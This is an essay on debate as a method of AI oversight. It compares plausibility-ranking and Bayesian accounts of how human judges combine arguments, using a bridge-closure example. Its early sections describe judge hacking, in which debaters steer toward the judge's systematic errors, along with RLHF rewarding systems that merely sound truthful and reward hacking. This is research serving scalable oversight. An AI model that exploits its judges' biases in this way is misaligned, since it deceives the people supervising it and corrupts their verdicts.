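# How human judges weigh competing arguments: plausible reasoning and probabilistic models

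## What a human judge of an AI debate has to weigh

After hearing both sides, a judge has to weigh their arguments to reach a verdict, as does a juror or an editor whose two referees disagree. Each must reach one answer from many claims, some backed by sources and some disputed by the other side. Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of this process. In one, the judge ranks claims by how plausible they are and compares the ranks. In the other, the judge treats each claim as more or less probable and revises those probabilities as the arguments come in. The two accounts agree on many easy cases but disagree on some ordinary ones.

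The disagreement matters in AI safety because one proposal for supervising AI systems, called debate, rests on human verdicts of this kind. Developers already train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people say which of several outputs is better and training pushes the system towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot, RLHF trains systems to sound truthful whether or not they are. This is an instance of a general problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a system on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone.

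### The debate protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second system to find faults in the first one's answer. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge might be told, for example, to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing". One agent's win is the other's loss, and both improve by playing against each other, as Go programs do.

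Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading before that reply would have picked Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues argue that when both agents are strong, the line they chose is evidence about all the lines they passed over, because an agent with a better objection would have used it.

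The proposal depends on the paper's central claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The theoretical support for this claim is an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can do only quick computations and checks a single agent's answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If the same judge watches perfect play between two opponents, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the presumably much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The 2018 experiment used a neural network as the judge, not a human. The network recognised handwritten digits with 59.4 per cent accuracy from six random pixels, and with 88.9 per cent accuracy when two debaters, one honest and one lying, chose the pixels. The paper left the question of whether people are good enough judges to future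 experiments.

One use of a verdict is as a training signal, which makes the winner's behaviour more likely next time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model this way, with a weaker language model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution to a mathematics problem. The solver's reward was the share of favourable votes and the critic's was the remainder, so six favourable votes gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Paying people to give that many verdicts would be too expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict what the human judge would say.

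The verdict can also be used to evaluate an answer and decide whether to accept it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how often such verdicts are right on programming tasks and logic puzzles with known solutions, again using language models as judges. They note that accepting a bad answer during training is worse than rejecting a good one, because it rewards the system for flawed reasoning rather than only withholding a reward.

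Debate protocols with human judges vary. In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree. Many later experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so the experimenter knows who should win. Michael and colleagues did this with questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Their judges gave a probability for each answer before the debate and again at every turn, and decided when to stop. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. After two extra rounds, a judge who ended with 0.8 on the correct answer scored about −0.42, and one who ended with 0.8 on the wrong answer scored about −2.42. Under this rule, judges score best on average when they report the probabilities they actually believe.

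Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a simpler format in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their judges read a finished exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, then picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

### Consultancy, the comparison

To measure what an opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge, who can usually question it, decides whether to accept that answer. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, and doubled its length limits so that judges saw as much argument per round as in a debate. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the consultant deliberately misleads the judge in half the sessions. Their judges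 were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

The comparison between debate and consultancy depends on how the consultancy is set up. A consultant that has to defend an answer it would not have given may be an unfairly weak baseline, so Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the system works out its own answer and then defends it. In either version, unlike in a debate, nobody but the judge raises objections, so a judge who does not think of the weak point in an argument will not hear about it.

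### A debate about a bridge

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a county closed a road bridge because of corrosion or because of a design fault. Exactly one of these answers is right. The debaters have read the county's files, but the judge has not and is not an engineer.

Debater A says that corrosion was the reason, and makes two claims:

- The last inspection found severe corrosion in the main girders.
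- The county closes a bridge when an inspection finds severe corrosion in the main girders.

Debater B says that the reason was a design fault, and offers one claim:

- A retired engineer who used to work on the county's bridges says that it was a design fault.

A premise is a claim that a speaker offers in support of another claim, and the conclusion is the claim that it supports. A's conclusion is that the county closed the bridge because of corrosion. A's two premises form a linked argument, which means that they support the conclusion only together. The inspection finding alone does not explain the closure, because the county might tolerate rust. The closure policy alone has no bearing on this particular bridge. If B knocks out either premise, A has nothing left. (One could spell out B's testimony as a linked argument too, with a second premise that the engineer knows the facts and is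 honest. It is simpler to count it as one premise whose strength depends on its source.)

Suppose A adds that the county has ordered new steel to replace rusted parts of the bridge. A's case is now a convergent argument, one in which each premise, or group of premises, supports the conclusion independently. If the inspection report turns out to be a forgery, the steel order still gives the conclusion some support.

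Under the rules proposed in "AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018), a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several, because otherwise the debate could not stay on a single line of argument. Suppose A supports a claim about a bridge with evidence about its steel and the results of an inspection. If B shows that the steel was for another bridge, B should win, whatever the inspection found. Irving and colleagues expected that judges might find this rule unintuitive and need explicit instructions. For a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only when the debater overstated their confidence in it. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

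Even in the short version of the bridge debate, the judge has to rate each claim, deciding how far to trust an inspection report that only the debaters have seen and how far to trust a retired engineer's word. Michael and colleagues made this part easier by marking quotations from the story as verified, so that a judge could separate the text from the debater's interpretation of it. The judge then has to combine the two premises about corrosion and decide how strong they are together if the inspection finding looks solid but the closure policy looks doubtful. The steel order provides a separate argument for the same side, and it is not obvious how much this should add to the first.

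The judge must also weigh objections. If A replies that the engineer retired before the closure, his testimony could lose all of its force or only some, since former colleagues may have told him the reason. The judge also has prior views, perhaps a general idea that old bridges rust. Experimenters treat these views differently. Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories so that judges would have almost no opinion in advance, and in 91 per cent of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45 and 55 per cent. Carro and colleagues wanted judges to have prior opinions, and balanced their groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Finally, the judge has to use these judgements of strength to choose one side, even when the two seem nearly equal.

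### Two accounts of the weighing

The first account comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, and the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton later changed parts of it. Rescher uses plausibility to rank statements by how strong a claim they have to acceptance, given the reliability of their sources. This rank is not a probability. A judge who reasons this way asks who vouches for the inspection finding and for the closure policy, and rates A's linked argument by the weaker of the two. The winning conclusion then stands as a presumption, a claim that people accept until someone gives sufficient reason against it.

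On the probabilistic account, the judge has degrees of belief, which are subjective probabilities between 0 and 1 that a statement is true. An argument is a piece of evidence, and its force depends on how much more one would expect that evidence if the conclusion were true than if it were false. Suppose an engineer blames a failure on the design, when the real cause may have been rust. If he has been complaining about the design for years, he would probably blame it either way, so his statement should move the judge very little. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability theory, determines how far the evidence should move a given starting belief, so the result also depends on the judge's prior view.

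The two accounts already differ on A's two premises. If both premises are good but neither is certain, the pair is as strong as the weaker premise under the first account. Under the second, the pair is usually weaker than that, because either premise could fail. If the strength of the engineer's testimony falls between those two values, A wins the debate under one account and may lose it under the other.

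### How judges weigh and how they should

Plausible reasoning and probabilistic models can each be used as a descriptive account of how people weigh arguments or a normative account of how they should. Evidence for the descriptive account does not support the normative one, or vice versa. If every judge rated linked arguments by the weakest premise, that would not make it a good rule, and a proof that probabilistic reasoning is consistent would not show that anybody reasons that way.

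*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work on debate as designing rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the human judge should evaluate their arguments. But training rewards whatever wins with the actual judge, whether or not that judge follows the rules. If the judge rates a chain of premises by its weakest member, a debater can add premises without penalty as long as each one is plausible, and training would favour long chains even where the chance of an error somewhere in them is high. If the judge counts only the best argument on each side, a debater gains nothing by looking for a second. Designers who don't know how their judges evaluate arguments can't tell which of these habits training will reward.

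In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that debaters can engage in judge hacking, which means steering a debate towards the points where a judge makes systematic errors. He suggests a jury as a partial remedy. A jury helps when the jurors' errors are largely unrelated, but it can make matters worse when they share a bias. A faulty way of combining premises that is common to most people would be a shared bias. It would also weaken the safety argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). One of that argument's four main claims is that a system which does well at debate is mostly honest, which is hard to maintain if some dishonest arguments reliably win.

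One response is to build a protocol that tolerates some human error. A UK AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly. Its protocol lets the agent attacking a claim overrule the human on that fraction, so the claim survives only if the argument for it does not depend on those answers. The post says that assumptions about people should be testable by experiment, but this one is hard to test because the questions that reach a human after trained debaters have argued may look nothing like the questions people normally answer. A low error rate on everyday questions may therefore not carry over to debate, and neither may the findings of any study of how people weigh everyday arguments.

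Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, had already made the general case for such experiments. They suspected that debate corrects judges' biases only when the judges are above some threshold of ability, and otherwise amplifies them, but nobody knew which side of the threshold people fall on. The AI systems of 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters as well as the judge. They asked how good untrained judges are, whether training helps, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another. In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and chose the liar as a result, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let judges ask questions after that.

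Most of what they asked for concerns how accurate judges are and how to make them more accurate. But an experimenter can't tell from accuracy alone which rule a judge used. A judge who correctly picks corrosion in the bridge debate could have ranked the premises or estimated probabilities. To tell these two methods apart, an experimenter needs cases in which they give different answers.

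## Plausible reasoning: Rescher's rules and Walton's changes to them

Greek speakers argued from plausibility in court long before anyone assigned it numbers. In their standard example, which Aristotle credits to the sophist Corax and Plato to the sophist Tisias, two men have had a fight without witnesses, and each accuses the other of starting it. The visibly smaller and weaker man asks the jury whether he would be likely to attack someone who was bound to beat him. According to Walton, Tindale and Gordon (2014), in *Applying Recent Argumentation Methods to Some Ancient Examples of Plausible Reasoning*, a juror judges this by imagining himself as the smaller man just before the fight. He sees that an attack would have ended in pain and humiliation, so he finds the accusation hard to accept. He can do this using only his sense of how people normally behave, without statistics about who starts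 fights.

The bigger man can argue in the same way that he was unlikely to attack someone so much smaller, because he knew how bad it would look in court. The jury now has a plausible reason to clear each man, although one of them must have struck first. New facts can weaken either argument. If the smaller man turns out to be an experienced boxer, for example, he had less reason to fear a beating. Plausibility also depends on the audience. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal (2014), in *Encuentros cercanos con argumentos del “tercer tipo”*, imagine the same trial in a community that punishes strong men severely for hitting weak ones. There the smaller man might have expected his opponent to hold back, so his argument is less plausible.

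Walton and his co-authors argue from this case that plausibility is not probability. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If it is 0.8 probable that the smaller man did not start the fight, it is 0.8 probable that the bigger man did, which leaves only 0.2 for the bigger man's innocence. Yet each man's plea is plausible. Crediting Rescher, they explain that plausibility depends on the evidence for one side of a dispute. But a probability can also depend on part of the evidence. Each man's innocence could be 0.8 probable given only what he himself stood to lose. The two probabilities conflict only if a juror applies both to all the evidence.

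The philosopher Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, gave plausibility three grades. A claim is plausible if it appears to be true, more plausible if it also fits with other things that appear to be true, and most plausible if it also passes a test. In his example, a man sees a coiled shape in a dark room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. When he looks back it has not moved, so he begins to think it is a rope. But snakes also lie still when they are numb with cold, so he prods it with a stick. Carneades was a sceptic, and on his theory the man never knows for certain that it is a rope, but he has enough reason to act as if it is. The grades rank claims without any arithmetic for combining them.

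### Rescher's conditions

Rescher's *Plausible Reasoning* (1976) supplied formal rules for combining plausible claims. According to Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal, he wanted to systematise reasoning from statements backed only by the reliability of their sources, and to find a way to draw conclusions when those sources contradict each other.

Rescher counts persons, oral tradition, common knowledge, sense perception, memory, conjecture and even principles such as simplicity as sources, according to *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty* (Welch, 2017). If several sources support a claim, it normally takes the highest rank among them, so a claim with sources at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 has a plausibility of 0.7. Rescher contrasts this with probability, where competing answers share a fixed total of 1, so one can gain only if another loses.

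Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal set out five conditions that plausibility values must meet:

1. Every claim has a value above 0 and no higher than 1. Even the least reliable source gives its claims some positive rank.
2. A tautology, such as "either the county closed the bridge or it did not", has the value 1.
3. Claims with the value 1 must be compatible with each other, both logically and in light of the facts.
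4. If a set of mutually consistent claims entails a further claim, the further claim is at least as plausible as the least plausible claim in the set. Rescher calls this the consequence condition.
5. A claim and its negation can both be highly plausible, for example at 0.9 each.

The fifth condition allows for cases like the two fighters, where claims contradict each other. Rescher has a separate procedure for choosing among such claims. Of the other conditions, the fourth matters most, and it determines how plausible two claims are together. In *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, Walton (1992) retraces Rescher's derivation for any two consistent claims A and B as follows.

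From the single premise "A and B", one can validly infer A. By the consequence condition, A is at least as plausible as "A and B". One can infer B in the same way, so B is also at least as plausible as "A and B". Whichever of the two has the lower value must therefore still reach the value of the pair:

min(plaus(A), plaus(B)) ≥ plaus(A and B)

Now take A and B as two separate premises. Together they entail "A and B", so the consequence condition gives the opposite inequality:

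plaus(A and B) ≥ min(plaus(A), plaus(B))

Both can hold only if the two sides are equal, so a conjunction is exactly as plausible as its less plausible part. If the inspection finding has a plausibility of 0.8 and the closure policy 0.6, their conjunction has 0.6. The second half of the derivation needs consistent premises, so a judge can give a claim and its negation 0.9 each without having to give the contradiction "A and not A" 0.9 as well.

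The conditions set only a lower limit on the plausibility of "A or B". Since A and B each entail "A or B", it is at least as plausible as the more plausible of the two. It can be much more plausible. For example, "The engineer is honest or he is not" has the value 1 even if each half has the value 0.3.

The consequence condition also sets only a minimum. A validly derived conclusion must be at least as plausible as the weakest premise, and a better argument may put it higher. Some accounts treat this minimum as a maximum. Early in his paper, Walton writes that a critic can never rationally rate the conclusion above the weakest premise, although he states the condition correctly soon afterwards. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal discuss a source with a reliability of 0.8 that asserts a claim with a prior plausibility of 0.2, and conclude that the argument cannot be worth more than 0.2. Rescher's condition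 guarantees that a validly derived conclusion has at least that value. In *Response*, published in the same journal issue as Walton's paper, Rescher (1992) complained that Walton had at one point dropped the words "at least". Without them, the tautology "R or not R", validly inferred from a barely plausible claim R, would have to take R's low value.

### Two counterexamples to the conjunction rule

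Walton tests the conjunction rule with an example about a man called Jones. One premise is that Jones is less than five feet tall, and the other is that he is an All-Star forward for the Los Angeles Lakers. The premises do not contradict each other logically, and there may be good evidence for each. By the rule, the conclusion that Jones is an All-Star forward under five feet tall should be as plausible as the less plausible premise, but it is implausible.

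Rescher answered that we must judge plausibility on all the background information. If both claims about Jones were highly plausible on all the evidence, the same evidence would support them jointly. This is a good reply in Jones's case, because anyone who knows his height has a strong reason to doubt that he is a star forward, so one of the two claims must get a lower rank. But the reply is hard to reconcile with how Walton and his co-authors later explained the case of the two fighters, in which each plea is plausible on its own side's evidence.

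In the second counterexample, the premises are that a coin's first flip will be heads and that its second flip will be heads, and the conclusion is that both will be. The conclusion is less plausible than either premise. The premises do not affect each other, and the only evidence is that the coin is fair, so looking at more evidence changes nothing. Rescher does not mention this case in his reply. The problem for the rule is worse when each premise is highly plausible. The chance that one roll of a die is not a six is about 0.83, but the chance of ten rolls without a six is about 0.16.

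Walton considered whether Rescher's compatibility requirement could solve the problem. On Walton's reading, every claim under evaluation must be "logically compatible and materially consonant" with the others. Material consonance might exclude the two claims about Jones. But Rescher explains it only as compatibility with certain fundamental facts, which he does not specify, and no fact excludes two heads in a row. Walton's own solution requires the person hearing an argument to find its premises plausible as a set. This protects the rule, but the judge must then know how plausible the premises are together before applying a rule that is supposed to provide that information.

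Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal report Rescher's own example against multiplying probabilities. An object is somewhere on a three-by-three grid. One source, which is right 70 per cent of the time, says the object is in the middle column, and another equally reliable source says it is in the middle row. If their errors are independent, the probability that the object is in the central square is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The object is therefore slightly more likely to be somewhere else, even though two fairly reliable sources agree well with each other. Under the conjunction rule, the central square would keep a plausibility of 0.7.

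The result is less strange than it looks, because a judge who had to name one square would still choose the central one. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, the next most probable squares have only 0.105 each. The philosopher John Pollock made a similar objection with a survey of 1,000 people, 790 of whom oppose state sponsorship of bullfighting. If each recorded answer has a 0.999 probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is only 0.37. Pollock thought it absurd that so many good premises should support the conclusion so weakly. But 0.37 is the probability that the survey contains no errors, and the claim that roughly 79 per cent of those people are opposed could still be true if several answers were wrong.

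### Linked and convergent arguments

Although Walton thought the conjunction rule had exceptions, he kept the weakest-premise rule for linked arguments. He defended it by appealing to what people do in a critical discussion, a dialogue in which one person tries to persuade another who doubts the conclusion. The doubter looks for the weakest premise, because the whole argument fails if that premise does. The arguer can therefore expect to persuade the doubter only as far as that premise allows.

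This reasoning does not apply to convergent arguments. Suppose Virgil and Vanessa each sincerely say that there is a fire at the university, and Virgil is much more reliable. Under the weakest-premise rule, the conclusion would be only as plausible as Vanessa's report. Walton instead makes the conclusion as plausible as its strongest line of support, so discrediting Vanessa does not weaken it as long as Virgil's report stands.

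Many real cases combine the two structures, so Walton also needed a rule for the combination. In his next version of the fire, each report comes with a conditional that connects it to the conclusion:

| Line of argument | Report | Conditional | Weaker premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passerby | A passerby reported smoke: 0.9 | If a passerby reported smoke, there is a fire: 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fire chief | The fire chief reported a fire: 0.6 | If the fire chief reported a fire, there is a fire: 0.8 | 0.6 |

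Walton's maxmin rule first takes the minimum plausibility within each linked argument and then the maximum of those minimums, which gives the conclusion that there is a fire a plausibility of 0.6. Taking the most plausible premise instead would give 0.9, but that premise is only that a passerby reported smoke, and such a report is poor evidence of a fire.

Rescher welcomed the attention to convergent arguments but correctly denied that they were a problem for his system. The consequence condition already covers them if each argument is deductively valid. The passerby's argument sets a minimum of 0.2 for the conclusion's plausibility and the fire chief's sets a minimum of 0.6, so the conclusion must have at least 0.6. Walton adds a reading on which the value is exactly 0.6, and he moves between the two readings. He first gives the conclusion of a convergent argument "the value of" its best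 premise, and later says that it is at least as plausible as that premise. If the value is exactly 0.6, the passerby's report adds nothing. On the other reading, the two reports together might make the conclusion more plausible than 0.6, but the rules don't determine how much more.

For longer arguments, the judge works through the steps in order and raises each conclusion where the rules require it. Suppose A supports B, which supports C, and they start at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. B rises to 0.6, and then C does too. If C had started at 0.7, it would have stayed there. Plausibility therefore doesn't fall along a chain of complete arguments, however long the chain is. Walton notes that a longer chain gives a critic more points to attack, and his *Abductive, presumptive and plausible arguments* reports Jeremy Bentham's view that each additional link weakens the evidence, as when a story passes through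 many people. The maxmin rule can't represent that loss.

The upward adjustment also means that circular arguments never make their conclusions more plausible. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal discuss physicists who see a certain track in a detector, take such a track to be the mark of a Higgs boson, and infer that the Higgs boson exists. The second premise could not be true unless the boson existed, so it is no more plausible than the conclusion already was. If the conclusion had a plausibility of 0.5, the weakest premise has at most 0.5, and the rule produces no increase. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford find this counterintuitive, since scientists often argue this way and the track seems to be evidence. A probabilistic model can treat the track as strong evidence if few other things could have produced it.

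### Conditionals that allow exceptions

Rescher's consequence condition covers only valid deductions, but most conditionals in everyday argument have exceptions. For example, a county that normally closes a bridge after finding severe corrosion may keep one open because it is on the only route to a hospital. Walton distinguishes must-conditionals, which have no exceptions and a value of 1, from might-conditionals, which hold in most typical cases and can have any value from 0 to 1. He allows 0 for claims that are useless for persuading anyone, which Rescher's first condition does not. In a 1977 book, Rescher had used the similar idea of a claim that ordinarily holds if another does, but for simplicity he assumed that people in a dispute never make mistakes about such connections.

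Walton proposes counting the conditional as one more linked premise, as he had already done in the fire example. If two premises have values of 0.8 and 0.6 and the conditional connecting them to the conclusion has a value of 0.4, the conclusion gets 0.4.

He compared this with a method from expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. A manual by the company Intelliware (1986) gave the rule that a stock is volatile if it is high-tech and in demand, and assigned it a confidence of 0.6. The program took the lower of the two premise values, 0.9 and 0.6, and multiplied it by the confidence in the rule to get 0.36. Applied to Walton's example, that method gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Walton multiplied all three numbers and reported about 0.2. Both results are below 0.4 because a doubtful connection further weakens an already doubtful premise.

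The program also differed from Walton's rules when two lines of argument supported the same conclusion. A second rule supported the conclusion that the stock was volatile, with a confidence of 0.56. The program combined this value with the first line's 0.36 by adding the two and subtracting their product (0.36 + 0.56 − 0.20 = 0.72). Walton would take the larger value, 0.56. He objected that the program did not check whether the two lines were independent, and might count a premise twice if both relied on it.

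Rescher objected to giving inferences a plausibility of their own. Under the product rule, the value of a conclusion is the value of the premise multiplied by the value of the inference. The worst possible inference, "from P, infer Q", has the value 0, so any conclusion Q also gets the value 0. The safest possible inference, "from P, infer Q or not Q", has the value 1, so its conclusion gets the value of P. But that conclusion is a tautology and must have the value 1, so every claim P would have to be certain. The objection is sound if the product rule fixes the exact value of the conclusion, and it works equally well against taking the minimum of the two values. It fails if the rule gives only a lower limit, because Q then has a value of at least 0, which is no restriction, and the tautology has at least the value of P, which is true.

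### What the numbers mean

Rescher's scale is ordinal, so its numbers only rank claims. With five grades, the values are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A value of 0.8 means the second grade from the top, not that such claims are true eight times in ten or twice as plausible as claims at 0.4. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal stress that Rescher wanted a simple qualitative calculus for saying whether one set of claims is more plausible than another, not a rival to the probability calculus with the same kind of numbers.

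Minimums and maximums suit such a scale because they depend only on order. One could replace the fire example's 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 with "slight", "fair", "high" and "very high", and the answer would still be "fair". Multiplication also depends on the sizes of the numbers. For example, if one linked argument has premises at 0.9 and 0.5 and another has two premises at 0.6, multiplication makes the first stronger, at 0.45 against 0.36. Relabeling the lowest grade from 0.5 to 0.1 keeps the grades in the same order but lowers the first argument's product to 0.09, which makes it the weaker one. Under the weakest-premise rule, the second argument is stronger with either label. Multiplying the grades is therefore meaningless if the judge has only a ranking.

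The ordinal scale also explains how a claim and its negation can both have a value of 0.9, since two opposed claims can both come from sources near the top of the list. The coin example is still a problem for the conjunction rule, because two heads in a row are less plausible than heads on the first flip, and that comparison depends only on order.

To apply the maxmin rule to the fire example, a judge has to decide whether the conditional about the fire chief is more or less plausible than the claim that a passerby reported smoke. These are very different kinds of claim, and the reliability of a source may not be enough to compare them. Welch describes more cautious systems in which some pairs of claims are not ranked against each other. These systems follow Rescher's rule that a claim is never more plausible than anything it entails, but they do not include his rule for conjunctions. They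 are so general that probabilities count as one kind of plausibility.

### Whether plausible reasoning is a third type

Logicians usually distinguish deductive arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, in which they make it probable. Many argumentation theorists add a third type but disagree about what belongs in it. In *Abductive, presumptive and plausible arguments*, Walton tries to distinguish the three candidates named in the title.

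Abductive reasoning infers the best available explanation. If a red marble is on the floor near a bag of red marbles, one can guess that it came from the bag. Presumptive reasoning leads to a presumption, which shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to deny it. For example, a court may presume that a missing person is dead so that the heirs can settle the estate, but it must withdraw the presumption if the person turns up. Plausible reasoning starts from what seems true and leads to a conclusion that also seems true.

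Walton thinks that arguments of the third type are always presumptive and plausible, and usually abductive, with expert opinion as an exception. When a doctor tells a patient that he has measles, the patient has a plausible reason to think so. Walton finds it forced to say that the patient should believe it because measles is the best explanation of what the doctor said. The engineer's testimony about the bridge is the same sort of argument, and a judge can accept it until a critical question casts doubt on it.

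These distinctions do not establish that plausible reasoning needs its own logic. Woods (2011), in *Whither Consequence?*, raises the possibility that people can draw plausible conclusions correctly even if there is no special relation of plausible consequence between premises and conclusion. Hahn and Oaksford go further and hold that plausibility is just subjective probability. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal find that the two share most of their features. Both depend on the audience and its background knowledge, change with new evidence, and allow for arguments of different strengths. They see plausibility as distinctive in that one can reason from contradictory information. They also point out that its defenders mostly contrast it with probability understood as statistical frequency. A juror can have a degree of belief about who started this fight even though the jury has no statistics about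 fights.

A theorem by the physicist Richard Cox helps show where plausible reasoning and probability differ. As CNRS's *Cox theorem* presents it, anyone who accepts a few postulates about plausibility has to use the rules of probability. One postulate is that information that makes a claim more plausible must make its negation less plausible. Rescher's fifth condition does not require this. Another is that if new information supports A and has no bearing on B, "A and B" must become more plausible. Under Rescher's conjunction rule, it may not. For example, if B has a plausibility of 0.6 and A rises from 0.8 to 0.9, "A and B" stays at 0.6. Defenders of a third type of reasoning therefore have to explain why a reasonable judge would reject these postulates. The second is hard to reject, because one of the two ways "A and B" could be false has become less likely.

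Walton did not settle whether plausibility is a kind of probability. In the paper on the three kinds of argument, he writes that plausibility "might turn out to be some special kind of probability". In two later books that Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal quote, he declined to reject outright the view that plausible reasoning reduces to a kind of inductive reasoning (2002) and wrote that it might represent some type of subjective probability (2008). In 2014, Walton and his co-authors suggested that subjective probability could instead be a kind of plausible reasoning. But he could not have reduced plausibility to probability and also kept the conjunction rule. In probability theory, two claims are together exactly as probable as the less probable one only if, apart from cases with zero probability, that claim could not be true without the other. The inspection finding and the closure policy are not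 related in this way, and neither are most premises that people combine in an argument.

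## The probabilistic account: arguments as evidence that changes a degree of belief

On the probabilistic account, a judge treats an argument as evidence that may change her existing beliefs, much as a doctor treats a test result.

Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, describes a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man crawl out through the broken window of a jewellery shop with a bag of jewels. The policeman concludes that the man is dishonest. This does not follow logically, since the man might own the shop and be protecting his stock on the way home from a masquerade. But it is plausible, because burglars climb out of shop windows far more often than owners do. Jaynes adds that policemen would learn to ignore such scenes if they saw them several times a night and the man always turned out to be innocent. He calls this kind of inference plausible reasoning,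 but his plausibilities obey the rules of probability, unlike Rescher's ranks.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or 4 to 1. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is:

[P(h) / P(¬h)] × [P(e | h) / P(e | ¬h)] = P(h | e) / P(¬h | e)

Here h is the conclusion, ¬h is its negation, e is the evidence, and P(h | e) is the probability of h given e. The first fraction is the prior odds, which the judge holds before hearing the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which the judge should hold afterwards.

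The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(h | e) is P(h and e) divided by P(e), and P(h and e) equals P(e | h) × P(h), so P(h | e) equals P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e). Dividing this equation by the corresponding one for ¬h cancels P(e) and gives the formula above.

In the debate about the bridge, the cause was either corrosion or a design fault. Suppose the judge begins with a degree of belief of 0.4 in the design fault, so her prior odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. She then hears that the retired engineer blames the design. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he would say this if it were true, and a 0.2 chance that he would say it if the cause were corrosion. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so her posterior odds are 4 × 0.67 = 2.67. To convert the odds to a probability, she divides them by one plus the odds, which gives 2.67/3.67 = 0.73. If the engineer has complained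 about the design for years, she might instead put the two chances at 0.9 and 0.75. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, and her belief rises from 0.4 to 0.44.

Hahn and Hornikx (2015) point out in *A normative framework for argument quality* that only the ratio of the two chances matters. If the engineer seldom talks to anyone and the chances are 0.08 and 0.02, the likelihood ratio is still 4 and the judge's degree of belief still ends at 0.73. Hahn and Hornikx also suggest that people may find ratios easier to estimate than absolute probabilities.

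Walton objected that judges often cannot put exact numbers on premises. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, reply that the numbers can be as coarse as the problem allows. A judge could use five values, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain", and check whether the verdict changes when she varies them. If she is unsure whether the engineer's likelihood ratio is 3 or 5, her degree of belief in the design fault ends up between 0.67 and 0.77, and she picks it in either case. If the ratio could be as low as 1.5, she might end up at 0.5 and be unable to settle the debate with rough numbers.

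### What makes an argument strong

Hahn and Oaksford propose this as a normative theory of argument. The premises are the evidence, and the strength of the argument depends on the prior and the likelihood ratio. Any reason for a conclusion can serve as evidence, not only an observation or a test result. In Hahn and Hornikx's example, crowds of people with digital cameras are a reason to think that London is a tourist destination, because one would expect fewer of them if it weren't. Cars with four wheels have a likelihood ratio of 1 and so give no support to that conclusion, because one would expect them just as much either way.

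On this account, an argument's strength can be measured by the judge's degree of belief after hearing it, or by how much the argument changed that belief. Hahn and Oaksford need the second measure to explain why "God exists, because God exists" is a bad argument. It is deductively valid, and a believer is fully convinced of its conclusion after hearing it, but she was just as convinced before.

Judges with different priors can therefore agree about an argument's strength and still disagree about its conclusion. If two judges initially give the conclusion probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and both give the argument a likelihood ratio of 4, their probabilities rise to 0.31 and 0.8. Hahn and Oaksford regard this as the right amount of relativity, since the judges must still agree about which arguments are stronger unless they disagree about the evidence. No argument can change the degree of belief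 of a judge whose prior is 0 or 1.

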